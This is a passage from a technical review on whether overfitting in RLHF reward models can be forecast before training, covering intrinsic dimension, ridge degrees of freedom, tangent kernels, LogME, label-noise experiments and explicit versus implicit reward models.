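Madhow and Wang draw weights at random until the network fits the training data. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but chose it to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the optimiser.

### What a count of functions leaves out

Geometric complexity gives every distinguishable distribution the same weight. Networks with random parameters, however, produce some functions far more often than others, because some functions fill a large part of the parameter space and others almost none of it.

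The difference affects predictions. Suppose people chose the short response in the first of the two comparisons between a short and a long response. Of the random models that fit this label, 86% also score the short response higher in the second pair, compared with 50% if the correlation were zero. Both families can produce all four combinations of labels, so they have the same parametric complexity. But the first will generalise better if people consistently prefer short responses, and worse if they want a short answer to one prompt and a long answer to the other.

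Parameter volume is only part of the answer, because training does not draw at random from the models that fit. Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture that favours simple ones, and training did not lead to a complex solution. The architecture mattered more there than the starting point. But the length of training and the strength of a weight penalty can determine whether a network fits the wrong labels at all. The theorems about random networks assume that it fits all of them, so they do not cover a reward model that stops after a single pass and still ranks some training pairs against their labels.

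## Estimates that use the pretrained model but no reward training

Most reward models start from a pretrained language model, and training usually changes the weights only slightly. How much noise a reward model fits therefore depends on the pretrained weights as well as the architecture. Developers have these weights before they buy any labels, so they can use them to predict overfitting.

### Intrinsic dimension

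In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) asked how few adjustable numbers fine-tuning needs. They wrote the weights as θ₀ + P(v), where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, v is a list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads v over all the weights. Training changes only v. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest d that reaches 90% of full fine-tuning's performance.

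RoBERTa-Large, a language model with about 355 million parameters, needed 207 numbers to learn to recognise paraphrases from 3,700 examples, and 774 for a similar task with 363,000 examples. BERT-Base, an older and smaller model, needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. Larger models generally had lower intrinsic dimensions. In a model that Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained themselves, the intrinsic dimension fell during pretraining. Checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension had smaller generalisation gaps.

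They proved that the gap is at most of the order of √(d/m) for m training examples. Ignoring the unknown constant, √(d/m) is 0.24 for the smaller paraphrase task and 0.05 for the larger one. They proved the bound only for models trained through the projection and left open whether ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space.

Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested the idea on Google's open Gemma-3 models, which they trained on school maths problems with 14 styles of worked solution. For each style, they found the smallest number of low-rank fine-tuning parameters that reached a set training accuracy. Styles that needed fewer parameters led to higher accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

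Their results complicate the earlier finding about model size. With very short solutions, the larger model needed 533 million parameters and the smaller one 31 million. But the comparison is uneven because the target accuracy was 63.0% for the larger model and only 24.3% for the smaller one.

Intrinsic dimension is no use for prediction before training, because measuring it takes more training than the sweep it would replace. Aghajanyan and colleagues tried 100 values of the dimension d for each model and task, with four learning rates for each value. Prasad and colleagues needed 20 to 30 runs for each style. They also tried a measure that takes less compute, the perplexity of the solutions under the pretrained model, which is high when the model gives the text a low probability. Its correlations with accuracy were 0.82 and 0.63, but on a set of puzzles about cubes, rectangles and number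 sequences, it ranked four styles in exactly the wrong order.

*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the number of dimensions that a frozen model's internal representations occupy. It finds between 5 and 38 in models with 768 to 4,096 units per layer. The estimate requires no fine-tuning, but the paper describes it as only a weak proxy for generalisation.

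### The spectrum of feature differences

For a linear head on frozen features, a developer can calculate how many weights the data and training procedure effectively leave free. The developer runs the language model on both responses in each comparison, subtracts their features to get the difference zᵢ, and sums ¼ zᵢzᵢᵀ over all comparisons. This sum is the Fisher information of a head whose weights are all zero. Its eigenvalues s measure how much information the comparisons provide about each direction in weight space.

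Suppose training minimises the total loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², a ridge penalty on large weights. The effective number of weights, or degrees of freedom, is then

Σ s / (s + λ), summed over all the eigenvalues.

A direction counts as one full weight if its eigenvalue is far above λ, and as almost nothing if its eigenvalue is far below λ.

For example, a head might have 4,096 weights and 60,000 comparisons, with the i-th eigenvalue equal to 60,000/i. The last column is the degrees of freedom divided by the number of comparisons, which is a rough estimate of the generalisation gap in loss.

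| Penalty (λ) | Degrees of freedom | Estimated gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 0.068 |
| 6 | 3,433 | 0.057 |
| 60 | 1,628 | 0.027 |
| 600 | 373 | 0.006 |
| 6,000 | 60 | 0.001 |

If the differences are in general position, the exact parametric complexity of the unpenalised head is 14,942 nats, whatever penalty the developer uses. The degrees of freedom also avoid the jump that occurs when weak features become exactly zero. If 100 eigenvalues are 60,000 and the rest are tiny, a penalty of 600 leaves 99 degrees of freedom, and setting the tiny eigenvalues to zero barely changes that number.

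The drawback is that the answer, unlike the Fisher volume, depends on λ and on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature has the same effect as dividing λ by four. As with the limit R on the length of the weights, the calculation is label-free only if the developer can choose λ without labels. Early stopping offers a way to do so. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η, stopped after t steps, behaves much like a penalty of λ = 1/(ηt), so the training schedule determines λ. This approximation is less accurate for the adaptive optimisers that developers normally use.

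With a billion-parameter language model, computing the features takes nearly all the time. For 60,000 comparisons with 500 tokens per response, it takes about 10¹⁷ operations, or 20 minutes on a chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is about a third of the computation needed for one pass of full fine-tuning. Computing the eigenvalues of a matrix with a few thousand rows takes seconds, and a random sample of the comparisons would probably be enough to estimate them.

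### Sparse and low-rank preferences

Even the degrees of freedom can overstate what there is to learn if people care about only a few features. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, assume that only k of the d weights differ from zero. They measure the average squared error in the estimated reward differences. Without sparsity, the best achievable error is of the order of d/n for n comparisons. With sparsity it is of the order of

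k ln(d/k) / n.

For 4,096 features of which 50 matter, k ln(d/k) is 220, so the error is about 19 times smaller, apart from constants. Yao and colleagues prove this rate for a method that tries every set of 50 features, which is not feasible. Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values is practical and nearly matches this rate, with an error of order k ln(d)/n, if the feature differences meet a condition on their spectrum. Without this condition, the guarantee weakens to the square root of that quantity. Yao and colleagues also report that methods of this kind predicted preferences better than common baselines on data for aligning language models.

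Sparsity also greatly reduces parametric complexity. A sparse head is a choice of 50 features plus an ordinary head with 50 weights. Adding the logarithm of the number of possible choices to Chardon and colleagues' upper bound for the 50-weight head gives at most about 670 nats for 60,000 comparisons, compared with 14,942 for the full head. But the developer has to know k before seeing the labels. Sparsity also depends on the coordinates used for the language model's features, because rotating the features can turn 50 nonzero weights into 4,096, even though it leaves the full head's complexity unchanged.

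Low rank plays the same role when a reward model includes annotator characteristics. If the weight matrix has rank r, the 40,960 weights in the earlier example reduce to about (4,096 + 10)·r, or 8,212 for rank 2. Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of weights, so rank 2 makes it about 2.2 times smaller in this example. When they added noisy features in experiments, their method remained stable while the methods without the rank limit deteriorated.

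### The tangent kernel at the pretrained weights

Fine-tuning the whole network changes the features, so the spectrum of the frozen ones may not be enough. If the weights move only a little, however, the reward is approximately linear in the change:

r(x; θ) ≈ r(x; θ₀) + ∇r(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇r lists how much the reward changes when each weight changes slightly. Fine-tuning then amounts to fitting a linear head with these gradients as its features. For comparison i, let gᵢ be the difference between the two responses' gradients. The tangent kernel K has entries Kᵢⱼ = gᵢ·gⱼ, and its eigenvalues, each divided by four, can replace s in the formula for degrees of freedom. The calculation uses only the pretrained weights and the compared responses, not the preference labels.

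Redundant parameters do not add nonzero eigenvalues to K. For the reward r = abx from the section on neural networks, Kᵢⱼ is (a² + b²)zᵢzⱼ, so K has a single nonzero eigenvalue although the model has two parameters. But the size of this eigenvalue depends on how the model splits the product ab between a and b. The factor a² + b² is 2 when a = b = 1 and 4.25 when a = 2 and b = ½, although the predictions are identical.

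If a new reward head's weights start at zero, small changes to the language model have no effect on the reward, so the reward's gradients with respect to the language model's weights are zero. The tangent kernel then contains only the frozen features and is the same for a linear head as for full fine-tuning. A random head avoids this but makes the kernel depend on the random draw. Training the head first, as in the two-stage method that *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) mentions in its summary of the theory, would also avoid this but requires labels. DPO does not have this problem because its implicit reward depends on the language model's output probabilities, whose gradients are not zero at the start.

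Each gradient of a billion-parameter model takes up 4 gigabytes, so storing 60,000 gradient differences would take 240 terabytes. Randomly projecting each difference to 10,000 numbers would reduce this to 2.4 gigabytes and roughly preserve the dot products. Researchers also use small samples. *On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley* (2026) points out that inverting the kernel takes time proportional to the cube of the product of the number of examples and the number of outputs. A reward model has only one output, so the time grows with the cube of the number of examples alone.

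Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, computed the kernel of GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, from 100 examples of each of six tasks. They modelled the k-th eigenvalue as proportional to k^(−2β) and estimated β, which measures how fast the eigenvalues fall. In theory, the error after fine-tuning on N examples shrinks like N^(−2β/(2β+1)), so a model with a higher β needs less data. For the three classification tasks, β was 0.62, 0.55 and 0.51, which matched the order of the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The order also matched for the three regression tasks.

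But the predicted differences are very small. Quadrupling the data should divide the error by 2.15 when β is 0.62 and by 2.01 when it is 0.51. In the experiments, fewer than 500 examples brought the model close to its best accuracy on the easiest classification task, while its accuracy on the hardest remained well behind. The tasks probably differ in ways that the spectrum does not capture.

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) used the kernel's condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest after adding a small constant to both. The paper computed it from 32 examples before a rank-8 fine-tune of RoBERTa-base (125 million parameters). Computing it took 33 to 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took 187 to 46,096 seconds. The table gives results for one choice of layers.

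| Task | Condition number | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 2,320 | 73.3% |
| Sentiment of film review sentences (SST-2) | 451 | 83.6% |
| Sentiment of business reviews (Yelp) | 39 | 88.2% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (IMDb) | 9.6 | 89.5% |

The order is perfect here and for two of the three other choices of layers. However, a developer normally has one task and several possible models, and the condition number was much less helpful for choosing between models. On the film reviews it ranged from 9.6 to 5,899 depending on the layers, while accuracy stayed between 89.49% and 89.56%. The theory behind the measure also bounds the training error, not the generalisation gap, and a low training error does not rule out overfitting.

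All these results assume that the network stays close to its linear approximation. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues encouraged this by penalizing distance from the pretrained weights, which barely reduced accuracy unless the penalty was very strong. They note that fine-tuning without such a penalty is not always linear.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) analyses a case that no fixed kernel can describe. The true reward depends on a single unknown direction in the space of d features, through a function that may be nonlinear. A two-layer network first aligns its hidden units with this direction, then fits the function by ridge regression. The alignment changes the network's useful features, so the kernel at the starting weights poorly predicts how much data the network needs. The analysis uses noisy numerical rewards instead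 of comparisons, and random starting weights instead of pretrained ones.

### Alignment between the kernel and the labels

Once some labels exist, a developer can check whether the pretrained model's gradients match them. Let yᵢ be +1 if the person chose the first response and −1 otherwise. *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (Deshpande, Achille and colleagues, 2021) scores a pretrained model by yᵀKy, which is large when examples with the same label have similar gradients. For comparisons, this score is the squared length of the sum of the chosen-minus-rejected gradients, so it measures how strongly the comparisons pull the weights in a common direction at the start of training.

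They also discuss the score yᵀK⁻¹y, which comes from a bound on the test error of very wide networks with random weights. Lower scores are better. They treat the score as a rough guide because the conditions of the bound's proof do not hold for pretrained networks.

Suppose the kernel for the previous section's two comparisons, each between a short and a long response, has ones on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. If people choose the short response both times, yᵀKy is 3.8 and yᵀK⁻¹y is 1.05. If they choose the short response once and the long one once, yᵀKy is 0.2 and yᵀK⁻¹y is 20. With the same kernel, the second set of labels is much harder to learn from this starting point.

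Deshpande and colleagues tested the alignment score on 30 pretrained image classifiers. They also tested a faster version that replaced the gradients with the network's features. Of the methods they compared, this version's ranking agreed best with accuracy after fine-tuning. On average it found the best of the 30 models in fewer than seven attempts, whereas random choice would take about 15. Compared with fine-tuning one model on a full data set, scoring all 30 took 0.41 times as long with features and 8.65 times as long with gradients, while fine-tuning all 30 took 48 times as long.

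### LogME

You, Liu and colleagues (2021) present *LogME*, a score for choosing a pretrained model. They put a linear head on the frozen features and assume that its weights follow a normal distribution with variance 1/α. They treat the labels as numbers equal to the head's output plus noise with variance 1/β. The probability of the labels averaged over all possible weights, called the marginal likelihood, then has an exact formula. The algorithm adjusts α and β to maximize it, usually in no more than three rounds. LogME is the logarithm of this maximum, divided by the number of labels.

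For a reward model, the inputs would be the feature differences and the preference labels. Each round of the algorithm calculates

γ = Σ βσ / (α + βσ),

where the σ are the eigenvalues of the features' Gram matrix. This is the ridge formula with λ = α/β, so LogME chooses the penalty from the training labels without cross-validation.

Kaichao You and colleagues compared LogME with the published accuracies of eight fine-tuned language models on seven language tasks. LogME ranked the available models perfectly on three of the tasks. For ten image models on nine tasks, the lowest rank correlation was about 0.5, which they translate into a 75% chance that the higher-scoring of two models is the better one. On a language task, LogME took 1,157 seconds, including 1,130 to compute features, while fine-tuning with a search over settings took 100,200 seconds. At a billion parameters, LogME would likewise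 need about as much compute as running the model once on the data.

Using the score means assuming that a model with good frozen features will also be good after fine-tuning. The score is the same for a linear head, a rank-8 correction and full fine-tuning, so a developer cannot use it to choose between them. It is also meant to predict performance on new data, not the generalisation gap.

### The effect of flipping 20% of the labels

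The table shows how each estimate would change on average if a fifth of the preference labels were flipped at random. The alignment scores are for the two short-or-long comparisons. The LogME result is for a large number of comparisons, with features that explain half the variation in the labels before the flips.

| Estimate | Uses labels | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees of freedom, with λ fixed | No | 373 | 373 |
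| Spectrum of the tangent kernel | No | – | Unchanged |
| Alignment, yᵀKy (higher is better) | Yes | 3.80 | 2.65 |
| yᵀK⁻¹y (lower is better) | Yes | 1.05 | 7.12 |
| LogME (higher is better) | Yes | −1.07 | −1.32 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Yes, and many training runs | – | Depends on the threshold |

Flipping labels leaves the degrees of freedom unchanged, but its effect on the gap depends on how one measures it. If 90% of people agree on a pair, flipping a fifth of the labels raises the variance of a label from 0.09 to 0.19, which roughly doubles the gap in squared error. The gap in Bradley–Terry loss changes much less, because an error of a given size in a predicted probability adds less to that loss when the true probability is closer to one half.

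Wrong labels should raise intrinsic dimension if the model has to reach a fixed training accuracy, since it then has to memorise some of them. When Prasad and colleagues replaced half the worked solutions with incorrect ones, the number of parameters needed rose from 3.9 million to 2.7 billion for one style of solution and from 2.1 million to 257 million for another. Accuracy on new problems fell by 12 to 13 percentage points in both cases, so the size of the increase was a poor predictor of the loss in accuracy.

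With a threshold of 90% of the fully fine-tuned model's performance, the answer is less clear, because flipping labels makes the training data harder but also makes the target easier to reach. A reward model that predicts 90% of clean labels correctly scores 74% on test labels when a fifth of them are flipped. The threshold therefore drops from 81% to 67%, which a model that predicts 78% of clean labels correctly can reach.

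Label noise also makes pretrained models harder to tell apart. If a second model's features explain 40% of the variation instead of 50%, its LogME is 0.09 nats per comparison lower with clean labels but only 0.02 lower after the flips. A low score may come from noisy labels or from a pretrained model that lacks the features people care about. Having people judge some pairs twice would help distinguish these causes.

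## What is known about overfitting in reward models, and whether the measures foresee it

A direct test of these measures would be easy to design. Researchers could train many reward models that differ in their heads, ranks or amounts of data, and check whether a measure computed before training correctly ranks the models by generalisation gap, as Jiang and colleagues did for image classifiers. A short literature search found no such study of reward models.

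For small heads, the test would take little computation. Training a hundred of the three-layer networks from the first section on 10,000 comparisons each would take about 47 minutes on an ordinary processor. If a measure were unrelated to the gaps, its Kendall's τ over a hundred models would usually fall between −0.14 and 0.14, so even a moderate correlation would be distinguishable from chance.

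*LEASE* (2024) is one of two studies that come fairly close to showing whether such measures predict overfitting in reward models. It proves an upper bound on a reward model's error on new comparisons. One term in the bound is the Rademacher complexity, so the bound is unlikely to be informative for networks that can fit random labels.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trains a linear head on frozen features from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 comparisons from each of four public datasets. All four heads are tested on the same set, which comes from one of the four datasets. Accuracy depended on the size of the learned reward differences and on "connectivity", which describes how well the training comparisons cover the test comparisons. Parametric complexity would not have helped predict which head was most accurate, because with 4,096 weights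 and 10,000 comparisons in general position it is about 6,760 nats for every dataset. However, the study compares only four datasets, and a random ranking of four would be completely right one time in 24. It also mostly concerns performance on a new distribution rather than the generalisation gap.

The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from experiments that changed the data, the model or the training, and we can ask what a flexibility measure would have predicted in each case.

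### Which comparisons a reward model memorises

Verhoeven and colleagues measured memorisation separately for each comparison. They took the average probability that reward models gave to the person's actual choice when the comparison was in their training data, and subtracted the average when it was not. The mean of this difference over all comparisons is a generalisation gap, measured in probability.

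Verhoeven and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with rank-32 corrections on 25 subsets of each of two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. PRISM has 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 people, who scored responses from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. COMMUNITY has 137,000 comparisons from about 770 people, who each time chose the best of four responses from a single language model. Each person's comparisons were in 20 of the 25 subsets of their dataset.

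The corrections have 22.5 million trainable parameters, or almost 500 for each training comparison in PRISM. A measure based on flexibility would therefore indicate that the model can memorise practically all of them. But the reward models predicted most comparisons correctly even without training on them, and strongly memorised comparisons were rare.

The models memorised strong preferences more than weak ones. Training on a comparison raised the predicted probability most when the person strongly preferred one response, but on held-out comparisons preference strength made little difference except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, because a good reward model would learn general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. They suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss encourages this, since widening the reward difference on an easy pair is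 a safe way to lower the loss.

Their training and measurement methods may explain part of this result. For PRISM, they followed Llama 2 in using a training loss that requires larger reward differences for stronger preferences. They still found the pattern on COMMUNITY, where they did not use this loss. But there they inferred the strength of a preference from how much different people agreed, and when two people label the same pair differently, no reward model can fit both labels.

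In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language models had written the two responses. The reward models ranked the 21 language models much as people did (τ between 0.81 and 0.85), presumably from their styles. When someone chose a response from an unpopular model, the reward models did badly on comparisons they hadn't trained on. On comparisons they had trained on, they did only moderately worse than usual, because they had memorised the exceptions to the rule they had learned about styles.

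COMMUNITY has only one language model, so this shortcut was not available. Instead, the reward models memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education, although they were given no information about the annotators. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these annotators and the others in their English or choice of topics. But nearly all of these annotators had joined in a second wave of recruitment, so the models may have learned a trace of how the dataset was built.

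On new comparisons, the models also favoured long responses that did what the user asked, and they had to memorise cases in which people chose a brief response or a refusal. The most strongly memorised region of PRISM contained chosen responses of a single word.

A measure that doesn't use the labels could not have identified these comparisons. The degrees of freedom from the previous section can be split among the comparisons, and each comparison's share shows how unusual its features are. A pair with a one-word response would probably have a large share whichever response won. But the reward models learn such a pair easily if the longer response won, and have to memorise it if the one-word response won.

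These findings are associations, and Verhoeven and colleagues do not claim that they are causal. They described each comparison using 84 automatically annotated features per response and the datasets' information about users and models. Together, these explained only about a third of the variation in memorisation. Some of the remaining variation is noise, because each comparison had only five held-out runs.

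### Predicting shortcuts before training

If shortcuts cause much of the overfitting, a developer might look for them in advance. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *DynaCF* by editing the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen response in each comparison while keeping its content. They recorded how much the reward difference changed and whether the preference reversed, then gave comparisons that were sensitive to these edits less weight in training.

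They trained reward models based on Qwen3-4B and tested them on RM-Bench, a benchmark whose hard section has comparisons where superficial cues point to the wrong response.

| When they calculated the sensitivity | All of RM-Bench | Hard section |
|---|---|---|
| Never (ordinary training) | 69.0% | 41.3% |
| Before training | 66.4% | 38.5% |
| Once, after a short warm-up | 67.7% | 40.2% |
| Repeatedly during training | 73.1% | 50.0% |

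Weighting comparisons by sensitivity to edits, calculated before training, produced a worse reward model than no weighting. Liu, Miao and colleagues explain that a reward model has not yet learned preferences at that point, so the scores pick out the wrong comparisons. The tangent kernel has a related weakness, because it depends on how the developer initialises the reward head. The weighting experiment measured sensitivity to edits rather than flexibility, and benchmark scores rather than a generalisation gap, so it is only a reason for caution about forecasts from an untrained head.

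### More than one pass through the data

The rule of training a reward model for only one pass over the data dates from early RLHF systems such as InstructGPT (2022), whose developers found that reward models overfit quickly. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, supports the rule. It describes reward models that memorised so much of the data that their performance collapsed on a second pass. Cohere made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then trained on 350,000 better ones with a much lower learning rate.

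Other developers have seen much milder effects. Verhoeven and colleagues got the best validation results after one pass but trained for three to study memorisation. Accuracy on new comparisons fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new pass, so the models had clearly memorised a lot by then. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models for five passes, and they still averaged 84.3% on RewardBench, another benchmark. A second pass is therefore risky but does not always do serious harm. It is hard to say why the results vary, because the experiments used different models, data and learning rates.

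The number of passes has no effect on the parameter count, the VC dimension, the Fisher volume or the parametric complexity. It does affect the degrees of freedom, because training twice as long has about the same effect as halving the ridge penalty. In the previous section's example of a linear head, if one pass corresponded to a penalty of 600, two passes would correspond to a penalty of about 300.

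| Passes | Penalty (λ) | Degrees of freedom | Estimated gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 373 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 300 | 613 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 200 | 805 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 120 | 1,109 | 0.018 |

The estimated gap doubles by the third pass but remains small, which is compatible with the gradual decline that Verhoeven and colleagues observed. The calculation does not predict the collapse at Cohere, perhaps because it assumes frozen features, and training a whole network changes them.

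### Model size and adapter rank

Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. It memorised slightly more than the 1-billion-parameter model, but its predictions for new comparisons hardly improved, so the generalisation gap grew a little. Memorisation of individual comparisons was strongly correlated between the two models, and the same features predicted it.

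Parameter count correctly predicts the direction of this change, but tripling it had only a small effect. Parametric complexity would predict no change, since both models can probably fit any labelling, which is also nearly right. We would need results from more than two model sizes to tell which prediction is better. A larger gap would not be a reason to prefer small models, since a larger model can still score higher. With ordinary training, Liu, Miao and colleagues' reward model scored 69.0% on RM-Bench with 4 billion parameters and 72.2% with 8 billion.

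The evidence on adapter rank is weaker. Verhoeven and colleagues used rank 32 throughout, and they cite studies of ordinary language models to argue that their results should carry over to full fine-tuning. In those studies, models with adapters generally memorised less of their training data than fully fine-tuned models that performed equally well, as a parameter count would predict. But comparing adapters with full fine-tuning does not show how the gap changes between rank 8 and rank 64, which a developer choosing between those ranks needs to know.

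### Flipped labels

Several researchers have flipped preference labels on purpose. This leaves every label-free measure unchanged, whatever happens to the reward model.

*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average reward difference was more sensitive, halving at 16.3% swapped labels for DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, and at 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B.

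The reward difference can fall without overfitting. Suppose 90% of people prefer response A to response B, and a reward model learns the label probabilities exactly. Its reward for A is then 2.20 higher than for B. Swapping 10% of the labels lowers A's share to 82% and the reward difference to 1.52. Swapping 18.75% lowers the share to 75% and the reward difference to 1.10, half its original value. The model still ranks A first until half of the labels are swapped. DeBERTa's result is therefore close to what we would expect from a model that fits no noise.

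Gemma's result is harder to explain. If a reward model learns the probabilities exactly, its reward difference falls to half the original value by the time 25% of labels are swapped, however strongly people agree. Gemma's reward differences were therefore either too small with the original labels or too large with the swapped ones, and only the second would be a sign of overfitting. Gemma was also more robust to noise than the other model, although its parameter count suggested the opposite. But the models also differ in architecture and pretraining, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

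Label noise also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about what people prefer, so this tendency must come from the pretrained model or the training procedure. A measure that accounts for which functions a network is more likely to learn might predict it, but a count of the distributions the network can produce would not.

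*Beyond Binary Preferences* found that the reward model's scores declined gradually as random noise in the labels increased. With completely random labels, the model scored 53.2% on RewardBench and 45.2% on RM-Bench, about what guessing would give. Comparisons about safety were least affected, probably because these preferences are clearer. Their RewardBench scores stayed between 74.3% and 89.5% at every noise level below complete randomness.

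*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels from a Bradley–Terry model, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the noiseless ones. The scaling trend kept the same mathematical form across several model sizes, though the fit was slightly looser. Bradley–Terry noise does less harm than swapping the same share of labels at random, because it mostly affects pairs of nearly equal quality.

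*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports simulations with a fixed network of depth 4 and width 64, in which noisier comparisons led to worse and less consistent results.

### Separation between groups of examples

Flipped labels do much more harm on some datasets than on others. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) relates this difference to the features of the pretrained model. Its theory covers DPO and similar methods when training stops after a limited number of steps.

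They consider two groups of prompts with opposite correct answers, for instance statements that the model should agree with and statements that it should reject. The features of each group cluster around their own direction in a space of d dimensions, and γ measures how tightly. If the two directions are far enough apart, the share of new examples that the model gets wrong is at most of the order of

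exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))).

With 512 features, the exponent is −34 for γ = 1, which makes the limit practically zero, and −0.75 for γ = 1/8, which makes it useless. The guarantee holds as long as the share of flipped labels, ε, is below one half by a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of examples required grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²). Raising the share of flipped labels from 10% to 30% therefore quadruples this minimum.

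Im and Li tested the theory on statements that express a desire to remove safety precautions or a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate). For each pretrained model, they measured the distance between the average features of the two groups.

| Model | Safety precautions | Acausal trades |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 |
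| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 |

Accuracy after training on flipped labels followed the same order. For both behaviours, the Instruct model was the most robust and the 3-billion-parameter model the least. The models also tolerated more noise when trained on the better separated behaviour. Ranking by parameter count would have rated the smallest model the safest and could not have distinguished the two larger ones, which have the same architecture.

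This is the most encouraging result for prediction before training, although three models and two behaviours are not much evidence. Separation can be measured without training, but a developer needs labels to form the two groups. The measure also depends on the scale of the features, which can differ between models.

Noise in those labels reduces the measured separation. If a fraction ε of the labels in two equally large groups is wrong, the distance between the groups' averages is multiplied by 1 − 2ε. With 20% wrong labels, the 5.1 for Llama-3.1-8B would become 3.1, slightly less than the smallest model's value with correct labels. A low separation, like a low LogME score, can therefore come from noisy labels or from unsuitable features.

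### Explicit and implicit reward models

Two reward models built from the same language model and trained on the same comparisons with the same loss can give very different results. An explicit reward model computes the reward with a linear head, while an implicit one computes it from the probabilities the language model assigns to responses, as in DPO. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

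| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models matched or outperformed the implicit models on data from the same source and did much better when the wording changed, but the implicit models did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code.

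An implicit reward model can recognise good responses without being able to generate them, so the difficulty of generation probably doesn't explain why implicit models are worse than explicit ones. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect routes in 99.3% of new cases, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it could not generate a single correct route.

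Razin and colleagues' own explanation is that implicit reward models depend more on the exact words than explicit ones do. Suppose the features are frozen, every response is a single token, and people prefer "Yes" to "No" in the training data. Training an implicit model then changes the weights for "Yes" and "No" but doesn't change the reward difference between "Sure" and "Nope". They prove that the implicit model's accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at 50%, even after it fits the training data perfectly. An explicit model changes the weights on the features, so it can also rank "Sure" above "Nope" if their features differ in a similar way.

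With longer responses, the implicit model can learn to prefer the opposite of what people prefer. In one experiment, people's preferred responses all expressed agreement with a statement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original responses perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models were right every time and the implicit ones only about 2% of the time. Raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one.

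Flexibility measures are unlikely to distinguish the explicit reward model from the implicit one. With a single training comparison between "Yes" and "No", both models can fit either label, so both have a parametric complexity of ln 2. If developers train the whole network, the two have almost the same number of parameters, and both can probably fit any labelling of the data. With frozen features, the explicit model's linear head might have 2,048 weights, while the implicit model has 2,048 for every token in its vocabulary. A parameter count would then correctly favour the explicit model on chat data from the same source. But the models' ranking reverses between the paraphrases and the change of subject, so any single number computed from the model family and the training comparisons would be wrong about one of them.

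Another calculation that could work is the tangent kernel between a training comparison and a new one, which requires examples of the new comparisons but not their labels. It measures how training on one comparison affects the model's prediction on another, whereas a flexibility measure describes only how much the model can fit. In the "Yes" and "Sure" example, the kernel is exactly zero for the implicit model, so training on one comparison has no effect on the other. For the explicit model, it is positive if the features are similar. A negative value would be a sign of reversals like those on the paraphrases.

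*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) reports a similar difference on a benchmark of 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses in different styles and prompts that call for one particular style. An explicit reward model based on Tulu-3-8B chose the better of two responses 62.7% of the time, while a DPO model with the same backbone did so 55.4% of the time. These are released models rather than a controlled pair, so their training may differ in other ways.

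### Richer features and conflicting annotators

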